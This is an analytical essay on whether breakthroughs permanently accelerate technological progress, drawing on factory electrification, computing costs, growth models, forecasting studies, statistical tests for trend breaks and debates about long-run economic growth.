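Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, yet by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*). In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, Paul David (1990) used this history to explain why measured productivity was growing slowly at the time even though microelectronics was advancing quickly.

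Output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute much of this change to electricity, whose share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80% during the decade.

Factory owners had been slow to switch to electricity because their existing plants still worked. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from rotating shafts and belts. Many owners kept this system and used electric motors to turn the shafts, each of which drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shafts. Factories could then be lighter, single-storey buildings, and workers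 could change one section without shutting down the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) finds that the savings in energy mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

Other events also helped. Electricity became much cheaper for factories after about 1914, as regional utilities built large power stations. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages relative to other prices were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright therefore reject a purely technological explanation, although the speed-up reached 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

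Rebuilding a factory brings a one-off gain, so this part of the speed-up should end once most factories have been rebuilt. But David and Wright see the 1920s as in many ways the start of a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Since most factory power was already electric by 1929, the switch alone can't account for such a long period. The delay before the speed-up also makes its cause harder to establish. It didn't appear in the first twenty years after Edison's power stations opened, and the next fifty years contain many other possible causes.

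### Temporary and self-sustaining acceleration

The economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses an equation that helps to show how long these effects should last. With an added factor δ for the productivity of research, it is

g = δR^λA^(−β)

A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate and R is research effort. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers may make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If λ is 1 and β is 3, then each time the level of technology doubles, a further 1% improvement takes eight times as much research.

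Models of this kind are called semi-endogenous because technology comes from research, but its long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows. For technology's growth rate g to stay constant, the growth of R^λ must offset the decline of A^(−β). If research effort R grows at a rate n, this requires λn = βg, so the steady growth rate is λn/β. For example, if λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year.

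Now suppose a breakthrough doubles δ once, so that the same research produces twice as much progress. Growth immediately doubles to 2% a year. But because technology is advancing faster, the difficulty of finding improvements also rises faster, while research effort still grows by only 3% a year. Growth therefore falls. It approaches its old rate of 1% because the long-run rate, λn/β, does not depend on δ.

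The breakthrough permanently raises the level of technology. Once growth returns to its old rate, g and R are the same as they would have been without the breakthrough, but δ is twice as large. For the equation to hold, A^β must also be twice as large, so the level of technology is 2^(1/β) times what it would have been.

Jones calculates how long growth takes to fall halfway back, assuming a steady rate of 1% a year and an initial rate of 2%:

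| β | Years until growth falls to 1.5% | Lasting gain in level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 | 32-fold |
| 1 | 41 | 2-fold |
| 3 | 14 | 26% |
| 5 | 8 | 15% |

He puts β at about 3 for the American economy, 0.2 for the density of computer chips, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. In the economy, doubling the productivity of research would put technology about 10% ahead of its old path after 14 years and eventually 26% ahead. For corn, the same doubling would eventually raise the level by only 10 to 12%. For chip density, which grew steadily at about 35% a year, half the extra growth would disappear in about six years, whereas at 1% annual growth that would take 203 years.

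If λ is 1, doubling research productivity eventually puts technology ahead of its old path by the time research effort takes to double, which is about 23 years in the example where effort grows by 3% a year. The breakthrough has the same long-run effect as suddenly doubling the number of researchers, which would otherwise have taken those 23 years. The change would look like an acceleration over the first few years, but like a jump when comparing the steady trends a century apart.

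Progress accelerates permanently only if research effort keeps growing faster than before, or if a new field opens up in which the difficulty of finding improvements rises more slowly. A breakthrough might open up such a field, but a better research tool alone does not guarantee one.

Faster growth can also sustain itself if better technology increases research effort. Technology might make people richer, so that they can pay more researchers, or it might do some of the research. Suppose R^λ rises in proportion to A^ρ and nothing else increases research effort. Then g is proportional to A^(ρ − β). Growth slows if ρ is less than β, stays constant if they are equal, and accelerates if ρ is greater. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition to define a self-sustaining acceleration. In its model, each extra point on an index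 of AI capabilities currently raises research productivity by about 9%, which is less than the 15% needed to meet the condition.

For example, if λ and β are both 1, each doubling of technology takes twice as much research as the one before. If a doubling also increases research effort by half, the next one takes a third longer, and progress slows. But if it triples research effort, the next doubling takes only two-thirds as long. If the first doubling takes three years, the second then takes two years, the third takes sixteen months, and so on. The intervals shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into nine years.

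No technology can improve without limit, and the condition for acceleration may stop holding long before a technology reaches its physical limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might speed up some research tasks while others still need people, data or computing power for experiments. As these inputs become scarcer relative to everything else, better AI adds less to research. An acceleration can therefore sustain itself for a while and then fade.

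Jones describes a similar feedback through automation. In his simplest model, machines perform a share α of research tasks, and a richer economy can afford more machines. Growth explodes once α reaches β, so if β were two-thirds, automating two-thirds of research would be enough. Jones estimates that β is 3 for the whole economy, in which case even automating all research would not make growth explode, although it would permanently raise the growth rate by half. If machines also did all the work of producing goods, growth would explode, provided there was no limit to how productive new ideas could be.

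Jones sees a problem with this model. Researchers have been automating parts of their work for at least a century, with computers, laboratory instruments and the internet, but growth in the United States has not increased. He adds that growth might have slowed without these tools, in which case major improvements in research helped keep growth steady instead of accelerating it.

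## Why do some trends stay steady when the technology changes?

Korzekwa names one exception to his claim, computer hardware, whose trends he describes as "remarkably smooth across major changes in underlying technology". The best known of these trends is Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. In 1965 he put the interval at one year. Ten years later he thought growth had slowed somewhat and forecast a longer interval.

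Chips are the latest stage in computing. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices with calculation by hand, which is how clerks did most arithmetic until about 1900. In a 1909 test by one manufacturer, mechanical adding machines made a clerk about six times as fast. Later machines added electric motors. Around 1940 engineers began to build computers from relays (electrically operated switches), and then from valves (vacuum tubes), which switch without moving parts. Transistors replaced valves from the mid-1950s. Manufacturers then put many transistors on one chip, called an integrated circuit, and in 1971 they put a whole processor on one chip, called a microprocessor.

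Nordhaus gives a value of 1 to someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. He then estimates what each machine's computing power cost after inflation. Between 1850 and 2006 the cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion. This table converts his logarithmic rates into ordinary percentages and halving times:

| Period | Main technology | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
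|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Hand, mechanical, electromechanical, relays | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945–55 | Valves | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | Valves, then transistors | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | Transistors, integrated circuits | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | Transistors, then microprocessors | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 46% | 14 months |

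The series is therefore far from steady, and its largest change came at about the time electronic computers arrived. Nordhaus's best estimate for the date is 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. The rate before 1945 is uncertain. In another calculation, Nordhaus estimated that productivity grew by around 3% a year in that period, probably close to the average for the whole economy. On either figure, progress then became many times faster.

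This acceleration doesn't seem to come from poor data or a change of measure. Nordhaus used addition speed for machines up to about 1944 and broader measures for later ones, but from 1900 to 1978 addition speed grew at nearly the same pace as his combined index. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, but this is small compared with the typical machine's rise from about 18 times the speed of hand calculation in 1900–39 to 118,000 times in the 1950s.

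The transistor is a much better counterexample. Costs fell about as fast in the decade after transistors entered computers as in the decade before, and the small difference could easily be chance. The first microprocessor came shortly before a slowdown, which Nordhaus could not explain. From about 1985, progress was more than three times as fast, although no new kind of machine appeared then. The date is approximate because his regression allowed the rate to change only once every ten years. He stresses that the gains of the last three decades came from improving one basic design. The speed-up might be a delayed effect of the microprocessor, like that of electric motors on factories, or it might have other causes, such as competition between computer makers.

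So hardware supports Korzekwa's claim in the 1940s and contradicts it in the 1950s, and the speed-up of the 1980s doesn't clearly fit either pattern. His word "smooth" describes the number of transistors on a chip better than the cost of computing. Between 1982 and 2001, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implies.

### A steady record made of unsteady methods

Progress in a single method often follows an S-curve. It is slow while the method is experimental, fast once the method works, and slow again as the method approaches its limits. If new methods arrive at the right times, the best available performance can still grow at a constant rate. In this invented example, each method starts at half the performance of the best one available:

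| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 16 | – | 32 |
| 15 | 128 | 64 | – | 128 |
| 20 | 256 | 512 | 256 | 512 |
| 25 | 256 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 30 | 256 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| 35 | 256 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 32,768 |

The last column shows the best available performance, which forecasters call the envelope of the S-curves. It quadruples every five years. No single method improves that steadily. Between years 15 and 20, method B improves eightfold while method A only doubles. A historian who compared the two methods would conclude that B had accelerated progress, even though the best available performance kept improving at the same rate.

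Yet B still made a great difference. If nobody had invented B or C, performance would have stayed at 256 from year 20 onwards. Extending the earlier trend therefore doesn't show what would have happened without them, because the trend could continue only if somebody kept inventing new methods. A breakthrough can make later progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, even if the trend doesn't accelerate. The transistor may have done this, if valves were approaching their limits.

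To explain a steady trend this way, we also need a reason for new methods to arrive on schedule. If method C arrives ten years late, the best available performance is 4,096 in both year 30 and year 35, and only 8,192 in year 40. Korzekwa suggests that inventors search more widely when an existing method stops improving. The argon flash, for example, would not have been necessary if arc lamps could have kept getting brighter. A wider search would make long delays less likely, but it doesn't explain why the overall pace should stay the same.

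### Small improvements, shared targets and growing effort

Progress may also look steady because it consists of many small, independent improvements. Suppose a technology receives an average of four equal improvements a year, at random times. The number in a given year will typically differ from the average by about two, or 50%. With 400 improvements a year, each a hundredth as large, the typical difference is about 20, or only 5%. An invention that supplies one of the 400 will be invisible in the trend. This could apply to computers because their performance depends on many parts. One formula Nordhaus uses combines calculation time, memory, word length and the speed of input and output. Averaging smooths out random variation, but it can't keep the rate constant if improvements become rarer or smaller.

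In the chip industry, a shared plan may have helped set the rate of progress. A new generation of chips needs new designs, materials and manufacturing equipment, which come from different companies. A company gains little by being ready years before the others and may lose its customers if it is late. From the 1990s, chipmakers published joint roadmaps that set out what each future generation would require and when, and Moore's law became partly a target. However, Nordhaus shows that computing costs were already falling rapidly before Moore made his first forecast in 1965, so targets based on it cannot explain the early decades. The acceleration of the 1980s also came before the joint roadmaps.

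The best-measured explanation is that research effort grew as improvements became harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would need about 36 years for a doubling that now takes two.

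An 18-fold increase over roughly 45 years is growth of 6 to 7% a year. Dividing this by the growth in chip density, about 35% a year, gives roughly 0.2, Jones's value of β for chips. In his growth equation, steadily growing effort returns the pace of progress to its old level after a breakthrough. Averaging over many small improvements does not have this effect.

The explanation is incomplete, because it assumes that research effort grows steadily. Chip companies could afford more researchers as their sales grew, but nothing guaranteed that sales would grow at the right rate. The explanation also concerns only chip density, so it can't explain why computing costs fell at a similar pace when computers used valves and early transistors, before the period that Bloom and colleagues compare.

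### How well steady trends predict

Computing attracts attention partly because its progress is so fast, but many slower technologies also have steady trends. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past rates of progress would have predicted the later costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and many chemicals. They distinguish two versions of a steady trend. In the first, costs scatter around a fixed line:

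y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

In the second, called a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the previous year ended:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change, and e and n are random errors. If cost falls unexpectedly far this year, then under the first version it should return to the trend line. Under the second, the gain is permanent and progress continues at its usual rate from the new level.

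A forecaster who uses the random walk estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error is then

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of K², where K is the estimated typical size of the yearly surprises. The τ term comes from future surprises, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from errors in the estimate of μ, which matter more at longer horizons and less with more data. With 20 yearly changes and a horizon of ten years, the typical error is about four times K. If K is 0.1, the forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

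Farmer and Lafond tested this by forecasting from each past date, using only the five changes before it. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The predicted errors matched the actual ones when the researchers assumed that 63% of each year's surprise repeats the next year. Under this assumption, an unusually good year tends to be followed by another good one, and then progress returns to its average rate. Even this brief acceleration may be partly an artefact, because averaging prices over each year can spread one sudden change over two years.

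The resulting forecasts are wide. The price of solar panels, for example, had fallen by about 10% a year, to $0.82 per watt in 2013. The model's median forecast for 2030 is about $0.15, but the typical error is a factor of nearly three in either direction. Farmer and Lafond gave a probability of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

The random walk made better forecasts on average than the fixed line, especially over short periods. Nagy and colleagues, who used fixed lines in their study of 62 technologies, found that the square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by 2.5% a year, so doubling the forecast horizon eventually makes the error about four times as large. Production data would seldom have helped a forecaster foresee these errors. Lafond and colleagues found that when a steady trend predicted too much or too little progress, the experience curve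 usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

Forecasters have also made systematic errors in both directions. In Farmer and Lafond's data, progress was slightly slower than predicted at horizons beyond 11 years. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of six energy technologies whose costs tended to fall faster than either experts or trend-based models predicted. The review also covers a forecast of transistor counts, for which researchers fitted Moore's law to data from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range, though four years is a short test of a trend fitted to 44 years of data.

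The success of these methods gives only limited evidence about the effect of breakthroughs. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. Many of the remaining series have only 15 or 20 yearly figures, so few can cover long periods both before and after a major breakthrough. The researchers saw several clear changes of trend, but these were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. So a forecaster can usually expect the present rate to continue, even if major breakthroughs sometimes change it.

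Farmer and Lafond's data also cast some doubt on the idea that steady trends are simply the sum of many small improvements. If fast technologies just received more improvements of the same size, K would grow with the square root of the rate of progress, so a technology that improved four times as fast would have surprises twice as large. They found that K grew with roughly the 0.72 power of the rate, which would make the surprises about 2.7 times as large. This suggests that individual improvements are also bigger, or more closely linked, in fast technologies. Even transistor prices, which fell by about 39% in an average year, would commonly fall by anywhere from 23% to 52%.

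### What follows a large advance?

Korzekwa has described two simple models of progress that closely resemble the fixed line and the random walk. In the first, an underlying trend depends only on time, and each new technology is a random draw from around it. For AI, he suggests a normal distribution centred on

G(t) = G₀e^(At)

where G is how good the technology is and A is the trend's growth rate. A very good draw today tells us little about the more distant future, except by slightly changing our estimates of the trend and of how widely the draws vary. In the second model there is no underlying trend. Advances happen at random times, each improves the technology by a random amount, and the gains accumulate.

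Suppose performance normally doubles every two years, and an advance suddenly raises it from 1 to 8. We want to know when it will reach 1,024:

| What happens after the advance | Expected wait for 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Performance returns to an underlying trend | about 20 years |
| Gains accumulate at the old average rate | about 14 years |
| The doubling time falls to one year | about 7 years |

Under the first model, the advance has arrived about six years early, and the next six years should bring little further progress. Under the second, the advance saves six years but doesn't change the later pace. Korzekwa's claim about breakthroughs requires a third possibility, that progress accelerates, which neither model includes.

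In unpublished work, he and his colleagues at AI Impacts checked the two models using advances in AI and other technologies. He reports that they found no evidence that the percentage size of an advance was independent of the time since the last advance or since the start of the trend. He then restates this as a finding that a large advance seems to have no effect on the later percentage rate of progress.

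The second statement doesn't follow from the first, because failing to find evidence that two things are independent does not show that they are independent. He may have meant that they found no evidence of *dependence*, which would at least fit the second statement. The wording matters because the two models make different predictions. If an underlying trend guides progress, a long wait should usually end in a large advance that catches up with the trend. If gains accumulate without such a trend, the size of an advance should not depend on the wait. Read literally, his first statement is compatible with an underlying trend, while the second favours accumulation.

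Korzekwa calls the work very preliminary. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, he and his colleagues did no rigorous statistics, and they chose the two models mainly because they were easy to check. They also focused on trends that were mostly exponential, which would tend to exclude the accelerations that matter here. He thinks a third model, in which advances come from a limited stock that gradually runs out, is closer to reality, but they did not test it because progress in their data was not slowing down. Farmer and Lafond's much larger test gives better evidence that gains accumulate, although it covers ordinary yearly changes in cost rather than breakthroughs.

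### When progress stops

Progress in many technologies is not steady. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines 11 series and counts 23 periods of progress, which lasted an average of 20 years, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21 years. These technologies therefore spent about 45% of the time on plateaus. For example, the average fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and had not improved again by 1970. The record for the longest bridge span did not increase for 45 years from 1937.

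The researchers identified plateaus by eye, without statistical tests, and in two of the 18, the energy of particle accelerators was still rising slowly. Most of the series also show only records, so they stay flat until someone sets a new one, even if ordinary machines are improving. The tractor data avoid this problem because they track an average. The series come from AI Impacts' search for jumps and a book of case studies by Sahal, so we can't use them to estimate how common plateaus are across all technologies.

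AI Impacts suggests, much like the S-curve account, that some plateaus may begin when engineers reach the best version of a basic design and end only when somebody introduces a different one. Other plateaus may have begun because physical limits left little to improve, cheap fuel reduced the demand for efficient tractors, regulations hindered progress, or the Second World War drew researchers to other work.

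The record for light intensity did not rise for 17 years after the argon flash of 1943. Lasers then raised it by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years. From 1976 it stayed flat for another 19 years, though average doubling times for the decades after 1960 hide this second plateau. When a technology alternates between progress and plateaus, any breakthrough that ends a plateau will look like an acceleration, even if it only restores an earlier pace of progress.

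## How can a real acceleration be told from noise?

We need to know whether progress accelerated before asking what caused it to. A trend can appear to speed up when the underlying pace hasn't changed, because some years bring more progress by luck and measurements contain errors. As a result, the second half of a steady series often looks steeper than the first.

Suppose researchers measure a technology once a year for 12 years. Performance doubles every two years in the first half of the period and every year in the second half. Each measurement is typically off by 0.3 doublings, or about 23%. The researchers know none of this. They could describe the data, on a logarithmic scale, in three ways:

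- a straight line, y = a + bt
- two lines that meet at a break, y = a + bt + d(t − t₀)D, where D is 0 before the date t₀ and 1 after it
- a curve that steepens throughout, y = a + bt + qt²

The broken line and the curve will always fit at least as well as the straight line, because either becomes a straight line if d or q is zero. A closer fit is therefore not enough. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, adds a penalty for each extra parameter:

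BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the fitted line, and k is the number of parameters. Lower is better. The three descriptions would give these results on average, with the fitted values in doublings since year 1:

| Description | k | RSS | BIC | Year 12 | Forecast for year 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 3.09 | −11.3 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
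| Two lines with a break | 4 | 0.72 | −23.8 | 8.3 | 14.3 |
| Steepening curve | 3 | 0.93 | −23.2 | 8.3 | 16.9 |

The straight line is clearly the worst. But the other two have nearly the same BIC, even though this series does have a break. Statisticians usually treat a BIC difference of less than 2 as negligible.

Researchers can just as easily mistake a smooth curve for a sudden break. If the true trend is a parabola, a broken line removes about 94% of the squared error that a straight line leaves. So a researcher who compares only these two fits will find a "break" in any trend that curves enough.

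A break date and a change of slope add two parameters to the straight line. With 12 points, the penalty is 2 ln 12, or about 4.97, so the break lowers BIC only if

12 ln(RSS without the break / RSS with it) > 4.97

With 12 points, the squared error must therefore fall by about 34% to justify a change of slope, since e^(−4.97/12) is 0.66. If the break also includes a jump, there are three extra parameters and the error must fall by 46%. With 50 points, a fall of 14% would justify a change of slope without a jump.

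For such a short series, 34% is a lenient standard. Random errors around a straight line will produce a fall that large about 6% of the time if the researchers fix the break date in advance, and more often if they choose it after looking at the data. This form of BIC also assumes that the errors are independent, which isn't true for a technology that follows a random walk.

### Searching for the break date

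A researcher who tries every possible date for a change in growth and keeps the best one has many chances to mistake noise for a real change. Economists faced this problem in the 1980s, when some argued that the growth of American output had changed since the Second World War. They could choose from several plausible causes, including a tax cut in 1964 and the oil shock of the early 1970s.

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, tested 154 dates for a break in quarterly data from 1948 to 1987. He calculated an F statistic for each date, which compares the improvement in fit with the remaining error. The highest was 6.14, for the beginning of 1950. According to the standard tables, chance alone would produce a value that high about three times in a thousand.

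He then simulated histories in which the trend never changed, 1,000 with a fixed trend line and 1,000 with a version of the random walk. When he searched each history for its best break date and applied the standard 5% threshold, he found a false break in 98% of the first set and nearly all of the second. The standard threshold was too low for these data even without a search. After he corrected it, searching still produced false breaks in 72% of the first set and 65% of the second. An F of 6.14 or more occurred in over 40% of the first set and about 70% of the second, so the 1950 break was not unusual.

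Searching a narrower range of dates makes a false break less likely but doesn't rule one out. When Christiano considered only dates between 1973 and 1978, to look for an effect of the oil shock, the corrected test still found a false break in 17 to 20% of the histories.

The same applies to breakthroughs. A historian who picks an invention because the curve bends near its date has already searched the data by eye, even if the date itself comes from a patent. Christiano points out that a researcher may not know how much searching went into a date that a colleague suggested.

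One remedy is a higher threshold. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives thresholds for a test that uses the largest statistic from all the dates searched. For a test of whether average yearly growth changed, the 5% threshold is 3.79 for a single date fixed in advance, 8.68 for a search of the middle 70% of the series, and 9.71 for a search of the middle 90%. These figures are only a rough guide for the 12-year example, but a threshold of 8.68 would require the squared error there to fall by about half instead of 34%.

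These thresholds are for long series and can still be too low for short ones. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, applied the test to a model of American economic growth with about 50 years of quarterly data. The largest statistic was 27. Chance should produce a value that large less than 1% of the time according to Andrews's method, but the probability was about 11% when Hansen simulated the test on data of the same length.

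Researchers usually don't search for the start of an acceleration in the first or last 15% of a series, because a line fitted to only a few points is unreliable. The test is therefore weak at detecting recent accelerations, the ones forecasters most need to detect. For example, the search would miss an acceleration that began in the last 18 months of a 12-year series.

A test may find a break without dating it precisely. Hansen's best estimate for the change in American growth was the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while another gave 1981 to 2011, which doesn't include the best estimate. A break like that would be hard to connect to any particular event. By contrast, his data showed a clear drop in the *variability* of growth around 1983, and the first method dated it to within a few months.

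A long series may have several breaks. Hansen describes methods that Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed for finding them. A researcher can test the whole series for one break, split the data there, and test each part again until no further break is significant, or choose all the break dates together to minimize the total squared error. The software company Estima warns in a manual that the Bai–Perron method can't handle a slope that changes without a jump in level, which is what a pure acceleration looks like. Researchers can test yearly growth rates instead, because a change in slope then becomes a change in the average growth rate.

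### Predicting later data

A break found by searching deserves more trust if it also predicts data that the researcher had not seen. In the 12-year example, the broken line and the curve give the same value for year 12, but by year 18 the curve is 2.6 doublings higher, which means performance about six times as high. Six more years of data would probably show which fits better, although BIC could not distinguish them using the first 12.

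Researchers who can't wait for new data can hide the most recent observations and try to predict them from the rest, as Nagy and colleagues and Farmer and Lafond did. This test loses its value if someone tries dozens of descriptions on the hidden data and reports only the best. A failed forecast also doesn't show whether the pace changed or the description was poor from the start.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to about 2,000 years of world population data. The curve fitted well, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, though they were apparently joking about the date. Within a decade, new data had begun to depart from the curve. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

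### Accelerations that come from the data

No statistical test can make up for measuring the wrong thing, and even the choice of scale can mislead. If a machine's success rate rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, its failure rate falls tenfold each time, but progress seems to have nearly stopped when measured by the success rate.

The choice of years can also create or remove a break. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, studied estimates of world population going back a million years. Using all of them, he found no significant break at 1800, around the time of the industrial revolution. A break appeared when he excluded the years after 1960, in which population growth levelled off.

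A record series is misleading in a different way, because it keeps lucky results and drops unlucky ones. Suppose companies release one new model of a machine each year, and each model is typically about one year of progress ahead of or behind a steady trend. If companies start releasing ten models a year, the best of each year's ten will be about a year and a half ahead of the trend on average. The record improves faster while the number of releases is rising, even though the average model does not. Once companies settle at ten a year, the record returns to its old pace. Going from ten to a hundred releases a year would put the record only about one more year ahead.

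Frequent releases also reveal progress sooner. The newest machine on sale is six months old on average with yearly releases, and about two weeks old with monthly ones. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore brings a one-time gain of more than five months, which can look like faster research. Plotting every release, including the poor ones, avoids most of these problems.

A change of source or measure can create a false break in a series. If the new source's figures are all 20% higher than the old one's, the series will seem to grow by an extra 20% where the two meet. Kremer's population figures come from several sources, with a join at 10,000 BC. To calculate growth over the 15,000 years before that date, he used the older source for both ends of the period. Comparing the two measures over years that both cover is a safer check, and Nordhaus was able to do this for computers.

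Kremer's intervals also range from ten years to 700,000. A plague or war can dominate growth over a decade but barely affects the average over thousands of years, so short intervals are noisier and he gave them less weight. Without those weights, his data suggest a break at 200 BC. He warned that this could be due to chance, since he had not chosen the date in advance.

### Did the world economy accelerate in steps?

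All these problems arise in the dispute over long-run economic growth. The world economy now doubles within a few decades, whereas early doublings took thousands of years. Researchers disagree about whether growth accelerated in a few steps or gradually throughout.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argues for steps. He describes history as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. The version he revised in 2000 uses 54 estimates of world output since about two million BC and finds three modes:

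| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In Hanson's account, a faster kind of activity can exist inside the old economy long before it is large enough to affect total growth. The change to farming was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. The change to industry has been so gradual that its midpoint in the model is 2020.

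Kremer explains the acceleration without any steps. More people means more potential inventors. Their inventions allow the world to support more people, who invent still more. In his simplest model, population p therefore grows at a rate proportional to its size:

(1/p) dp/dt = cp

The solution is a hyperbola on which each doubling takes half as long as the last, so population reaches infinity at a definite date. Kremer found that this described most of history well until recent decades, when people became richer and had fewer children. He also found that among regions that had no contact before about 1500, technology and population had grown faster in those that started with more people.

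Roodman applied a similar idea to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, but allowed for random shocks such as plagues and wars. When he plots output on an ordinary scale, it is almost flat until it shoots up at the end. On a logarithmic scale, it still bends upward. When he also makes the time axis logarithmic, counting back from 2047, the data lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like "gentle ripples". He chose 2047 because output in his model most likely becomes infinite that year, which he regards as impossible.

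Hanson's growth modes fit his data better than a simple hyperbola does, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%, but they use eight adjustable numbers where a hyperbola needs only two or three. If his 54 estimates were independent, the modes would still score much better on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra adjustable numbers, because the modes' squared errors are roughly 35 times smaller. However, historians worked out many of the early estimates from the same limited evidence.

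Later data are a fairer test, and neither account fits them well. Hanson's model implies that output should have doubled about every 13 years in the early twenty-first century, but according to Roodman's figures, it took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to one date and simulating the path to the next. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the chance of three particular results in a row above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand, and the chance of such a run anywhere among his 14 tests would be at most 1.2%. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that his model can't fully account for the industrial revolution. Growth since 1990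 has been slower than the model predicts.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early data can support either pattern. He reports that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He accepts that growth increased in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend, and a single transition fits at least as well.

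The early acceleration in Kremer's table depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. The table gives a population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. From these figures, the doubling time fell from about 1,850 years before AD 1 to about 1,130 years after it. If the population in AD 1 was really one and a half times as large, at 255 million, growth slowed instead, with the doubling time rising from about 1,670 years to about 2,030.

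The population estimates may also reflect the theories of the people who made them. Kremer noticed that the historians behind most of his figures seemed to believe that population rises after a major invention and then levels off until the next one. If that belief guided their guesses, the estimates would show steps even if none occurred.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Garfinkel that when the data are unreliable, we should fall back on whatever we thought more plausible beforehand. He prefers gradual acceleration because it needs fewer parameters, and because growth kept speeding up after 1500 instead of switching once to a new rate. Other commenters found discrete steps more plausible, since historians can tell specific stories about what caused them.

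Roodman raised a different objection in the comments on Garfinkel's post. Kremer's hypothesis is a special case of the equation

g = sy^B

where g is the growth rate, y is output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and proportional to output if B is 1. Garfinkel argued mainly against a B of 1, but any B above 0 means that growth accelerates as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. He nevertheless concedes that the acceleration may have come in episodes. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, still considers the data a reasonable fit with continuous acceleration, but an ambiguous one.

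If Hanson is right, growth would have stayed near its old rate unless something as new as farming had appeared, so the historical rise in growth is evidence that discrete breakthroughs cause acceleration. If Kremer or Roodman is right, growth speeds up because the population or the economy gets larger. Inventions are still necessary, but no single one matters much, because a larger world would soon have produced others. In that case, the rise in growth doesn't support the claim that discrete breakthroughs cause acceleration.

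Even Hanson's account supports that claim less than it seems to. He suggests that a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, in which case growth causes the breakthrough. He also tentatively attributes the industrial mode to specialists beginning to share knowledge through networks, not to any one invention, and he notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. This was a gradual change in how people worked, with no single event that Korzekwa could count as a major advance.

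## How can the cause of an acceleration be identified?

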